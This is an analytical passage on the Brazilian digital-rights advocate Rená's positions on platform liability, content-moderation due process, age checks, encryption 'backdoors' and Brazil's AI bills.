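The main argument for the old rule is that it protected lawful speech. The Internet Society's *Article 19 of the Marco Civil* describes the rule's purpose as preventing censorship and arbitrary removals. Leonardi had defended it on the same grounds during the consultation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, had warned of such dangers and wrote after the ruling that some had come true.

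The main argument against the old rule is still the delay Thompson warned of, which was worst for people without the money or time to go to court. The ruling arguably strikes a reasonable balance by still requiring a court order for defamation, where powerful people are especially likely to complain about fair criticism. For other posts, private companies have to decide what is unlawful, often quickly.

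APC instead argued that existing law already made platforms liable for their own acts, such as promoting illegal posts, and that the court ignored this distinction. Rená blamed Congress more, because it had failed since 2014 to specify what platforms must do. Rená argued that this failure led the court to take a leading role in governing the internet.

### Due process and age checks

Rená made that criticism on 6 April 2026, in a talk to the Social Communication Council. The Senado Federal transcript lists Rená as CDR's representative, so the talk gave the coalition's position as well as Rená's own. The talk was mainly about the ECA Digital, a 2025 law that protects children and adolescents online and took effect in March 2026.

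Rená was most interested in Article 30 of the new law, on due process in content moderation. Suppose a platform removes a nurse's video about breast cancer because a program mistakes it for pornography. Under the five requirements that Rená described, the platform must:

1. tell the nurse about the removal;
2. explain which rule the video broke, and whether a person or an AI system made the decision;
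3. let the nurse appeal;
4. make the appeal tool easy to find and use;
5. set deadlines for the appeal and the answer.

Rená argued that people whose removal requests are refused should have the same protections, so the procedure can correct platforms that remove too little as well as those that remove too much.

Due process began as a protection against the state. Rená argued that it should also apply to companies because platforms have similarly lopsided power over their users and can abuse it in the same way. Brazilian lawyers call this application between private parties the "horizontal" effect of fundamental rights. The Supreme Court had already told platforms to provide due process, and Rená described Article 30 as the first ordinary law to define what that requires. Rená wanted Congress to extend it beyond children, for example to elections and to journalists whose work platforms take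 down.

As evidence, Rená cited a study of court decisions that found a platform's moderation wrong. In more than 80% of them, the problem was that the company had given no proper reason, and companies often couldn't give one even to the judge. The figure covers only disputes that platforms lost in court, so it doesn't show how often moderation goes wrong. It is better evidence that users need reasons, since without them they can hardly know whether to appeal.

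Rená also said that the debate had shifted since 2014. The Marco Civil dealt with unlawful posts and the people who wrote them. The debate is now about how posts reach people, because a platform can leave a post up without spreading it. Rená therefore counted decisions about what to promote or show as part of moderation.

Rená's main demand on age checks was that services check age without checking identity. A site needs only the visitor's age range, such as over 18 or under 12, and whoever confirms it should not learn which site the check is for. Rená compared this to showing a driving licence at the entrance to the Senate. The traffic department that issued the licence rightly doesn't find out about the visit, but the guard can see the licence number and expiry date, which the Senate doesn't need.

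This is hard to reconcile with Rená's description, elsewhere in the talk, of app stores as a bottleneck where safety measures would work well. A store already knows which apps a person downloads, so a store that vouched for the person's age would break Rená's second condition. Thiago Tavares, president of the online-safety group SaferNet Brasil, told the same hearing that Apple now asks Brazilian users for a taxpayer number because of a tax reform, and that this could also help with age checks. Using the number that way would be convenient, but it would tie age to identity. Rená left it to the data protection agency, the ANPD, to work out the stores' role.

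Shared phones are another difficulty, because proof of the owner's age doesn't show the age of a child who borrows the phone. Tavares said shared phones account for one in five instances of internet access in Brazil. Rená liked the idea of separating different people's use of one device, but warned regulators against writing rules as if every phone ran Android or iOS.

A council member asked whether the ANPD was ready for all this. Rená answered that nothing in an information society is ever ready, and agreed with Mielli that the agency could become the best regulator available. To avoid overloading it, he suggested a design by the legal scholar Alexandre Veronese, in which the ANPD would bring in other bodies, such as prosecutors or the telecommunications regulator, for particular problems. That would help an agency whose 2026 budget is only 34 million reais, according to Tavares, but it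 might make it less clear who is responsible for a bad decision.

Rená told the council that further decrees were coming. Slides from Undime, an association of municipal education officials, list two from 2026: Decree 12.975, which updates the Marco Civil's rules after the ruling, and Decree 12.976, which covers, among other things, removing intimate content within two hours.

### Encryption and "portas clandestinas"

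*Portas clandestinas* (2022), which Rená wrote for IRIS a little over a month after joining the centre, is about the English word "backdoor", which Brazilians use when writing about encryption. Rená thought hardly anybody in Brazil understood the word, though almost everybody had heard it.

Adapting a definition from the security researcher Jonathan Zdziarski, Rená defined a backdoor as something that runs on a computer without the owner's consent, subverts the purposes the owner knows about, and is controlled by somebody the owner doesn't know about. For example, if a messaging app promised that only the sender and the recipient could read a message, but its maker had secretly given the police a way in, users would go on trusting a promise that was no longer true.

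The literal translation of "backdoor", *porta dos fundos*, has a sexual double meaning in Brazil and is also the name of a famous comedy group. Rená found that people struggle to discuss a dry subject seriously when the key term makes them laugh. *Porta clandestina* ("clandestine door") avoids the joke and makes clear to newcomers that the entrance is secret.

The choice matters because journalists, legislative advisers and members of Congress have to discuss proposals for such access. If they don't understand the term, they may miss what Rená called a paradox, that the state would adopt a form of insecurity as a tool of public security. Rená also wanted Portuguese terms for "end-to-end", "hash" and "VPN", arguing that fewer people take part in the debate each time an expert uses the English term.

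But "clandestine" suggests wrongdoing, and Rená openly described the new term as a provocation against the legitimacy of backdoors. A supporter of police access could fairly reply that a backdoor isn't clandestine if Congress debates and passes a law requiring it. Rená could answer that users still wouldn't know when somebody was using the backdoor. Even so, the word fits a secret flaw better than a power set out in a public law.

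Rená's 2022 article on Article 19 mentions that judges had blocked WhatsApp in Brazil because it didn't comply with interception orders. In 2016 the Supreme Court received two cases on whether such blocks were constitutional, and it had not decided them when Rená wrote. He later wrote *Hacking Governamental* (Dutra, Santarém and colleagues, 2023) with three co-authors. It is a systematic review of research on government hacking, another way for the state to access protected data.

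### AI law

Almost all of Rená's arguments about AI law date from 2022, and most are about Bill 21/2020, which the Chamber of Deputies passed in September 2021. Rená has signed few texts on its successor, Bill 2338/2023.

Rená's fullest statement is the talk he gave for IRIS to the Committee of Jurists on 28 April 2022. The slides, *Inteligência artificial e regulação*, list five problems with the bill and a proposal for each.

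| Problem | Proposal |
|---|---|
| The Chamber allowed too little public participation | Hold no vote until there is a transparent and collaborative draft |
| The bill has few binding rules | Define terms, guarantee rights and impose duties |
| Its principles are weak or only implied | Commit to anti-racism and protection against intolerance |
| Its liability rules are confused and harmful | Make companies liable without proof of fault, and individuals only if they are at fault |
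| It has no inspections, penalties or impact assessments | Create them, and make developers and users of AI estimate and prevent harm |

On liability, suppose a hospital's diagnostic program misses a tumour. The patient wouldn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The hospital might have to pay first, and could then recover money from the developer according to how much each contributed to the harm. Rená told the committee that nobody is obliged to work with AI, and that companies that want to innovate must pay for their mistakes. Otherwise, the cost would fall on people who are already vulnerable.

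This is much stricter than Article 19 was for platforms. The difference makes sense if each company should answer for its own activities, as Rená had stressed about the Marco Civil. A hospital chooses to use the system that produces a diagnosis, whereas a platform's users write their own posts.

Rená asked for an online public consultation on the committee's draft, similar to the one the Ministry of Justice had held for the Marco Civil. According to the Senado Federal transcript, committee member Fabricio da Mota Alves replied that the committee's work would end once it delivered the text. He thought the Senate could still open the draft to comments, and senators could propose amendments. His account of the procedure was reasonable, but it didn't guarantee ordinary people a say.

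#### Racism and facial recognition

Rená told the committee that the bill's promise to "mitigate" discrimination was too weak and that the law should aim to eliminate it. The bill set no limits on AI in public security, though campaigners were trying to ban facial recognition there. Rená said facial recognition had proved inescapably racist. Rená also complained that Brazil's data protection law doesn't guarantee human review of automated decisions.

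Another example was Twitter's photo-cropping tool, which Rená said had cut Barack Obama out of pictures and had even favored a white dog. Rená argued that a company that can't explain why its tool discriminates should not offer it to the public. This is narrower than a ban on all hard-to-explain systems, because it applies only after someone has found discrimination.

Dora Kaufman, an AI researcher on the same panel, doubted that demanding an end to all discrimination was useful, because without AI the decisions would be made by people, who are biased too. Her objection is good where a program would decide more fairly than the staff it replaces. But Edson Prestes, a computer scientist who also spoke, pointed out that one can ask a person why they refused somebody credit, which is much harder with an opaque program.

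Rená argued that the law should first state the principle of anti-racism and leave its limits for later. Once a law commits Brazil to anti-racism, people can debate how to fulfil that commitment instead of whether to make it.

Rená proposed wording from the Inter-American convention against racism that covered any distinction with the "purpose or effect" of restricting people's equal rights. It could apply to the bank in the earlier example, whose lending program never considers race. He also proposed making anti-racism an express principle of the law, with a duty to find and remove biases that cause racial inequality. CDR asked for nearly the same thing in its submission two months later. The coalition may have taken the idea from Rená or IRIS, though both could have drawn on an earlier text.

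In the English version of IRIS's submission, *Brazilian Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2022), Rená and the other authors also criticised the bill for ignoring algorithmic racism. Rená has continued to work on race since then. At the April 2026 hearing, Rená mentioned coordinating Aqualtune Lab's working group on diversity and updating its guide to running anti-racist events, which includes a directory of experts.

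#### The Committee of Jurists

Rená described the committee's work in IRIS's *Artificial intelligence in Brazil* (May 2022), a six-part article modelled on the Star Wars films. It began with the Chamber's approval of Bill 21/2020, which Rená called "a tragedy". The second part described the bill as a defective copy of other proposals. Rená believed its backers had weakened it on purpose, because fewer rules leave the market freer to follow private interests. In the third part, Rená welcomed the Senate's decision to slow down and appoint 18 specialists.

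The fourth part covered who those specialists were. CDR had criticised the committee for having no Black or Indigenous members and for drawing too heavily on certain regions. The committee responded by holding 12 public panels with 60 speakers. Rená counted a quarter of them as Black, which he called "a low number" but "a substantial advance". The committee also extended the deadline for written public comments by four weeks, to 10 June.

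The reply addressed only part of the criticism, because the speakers could advise but the same 18 people would write the draft. Caroline Tauk, a federal judge who had helped write the original Bill 21/2020, made a similar point about the lack of technologists at the April hearing. The Senate's rules allowed only people with legal training on the committee, which explains why it had no engineers but not why it had no Black or Indigenous jurists.

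In the last two parts, Rená warned that interests defeated in the committee could try again in the Senate, and that the Chamber would then choose between its own text and the Senate's. Rená praised the committee's efforts at participation but wasn't confident that they would lead to a good law.

The committee presented its draft in December 2022, with a report of more than 900 pages, according to Covington & Burling's *Brazil's Senate Committee Publishes AI Report and Draft AI Law* (2023). Senate president Rodrigo Pacheco introduced the text as a new bill, 2338/2023, so the Chamber didn't face quite the choice Rená had predicted. If deputies amend a Senate bill, it goes back to the Senate. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024, and the Chamber set up a special committee on 20 May 2025, with deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro in charge of the text (Brownpipe's *Comissão da Câmara avança na regulamentação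 da inteligência artificial*). Brazil still had no general AI law in April 2026, when Rená told the Social Communication Council that AI could be "a great next candidate" for regulation.
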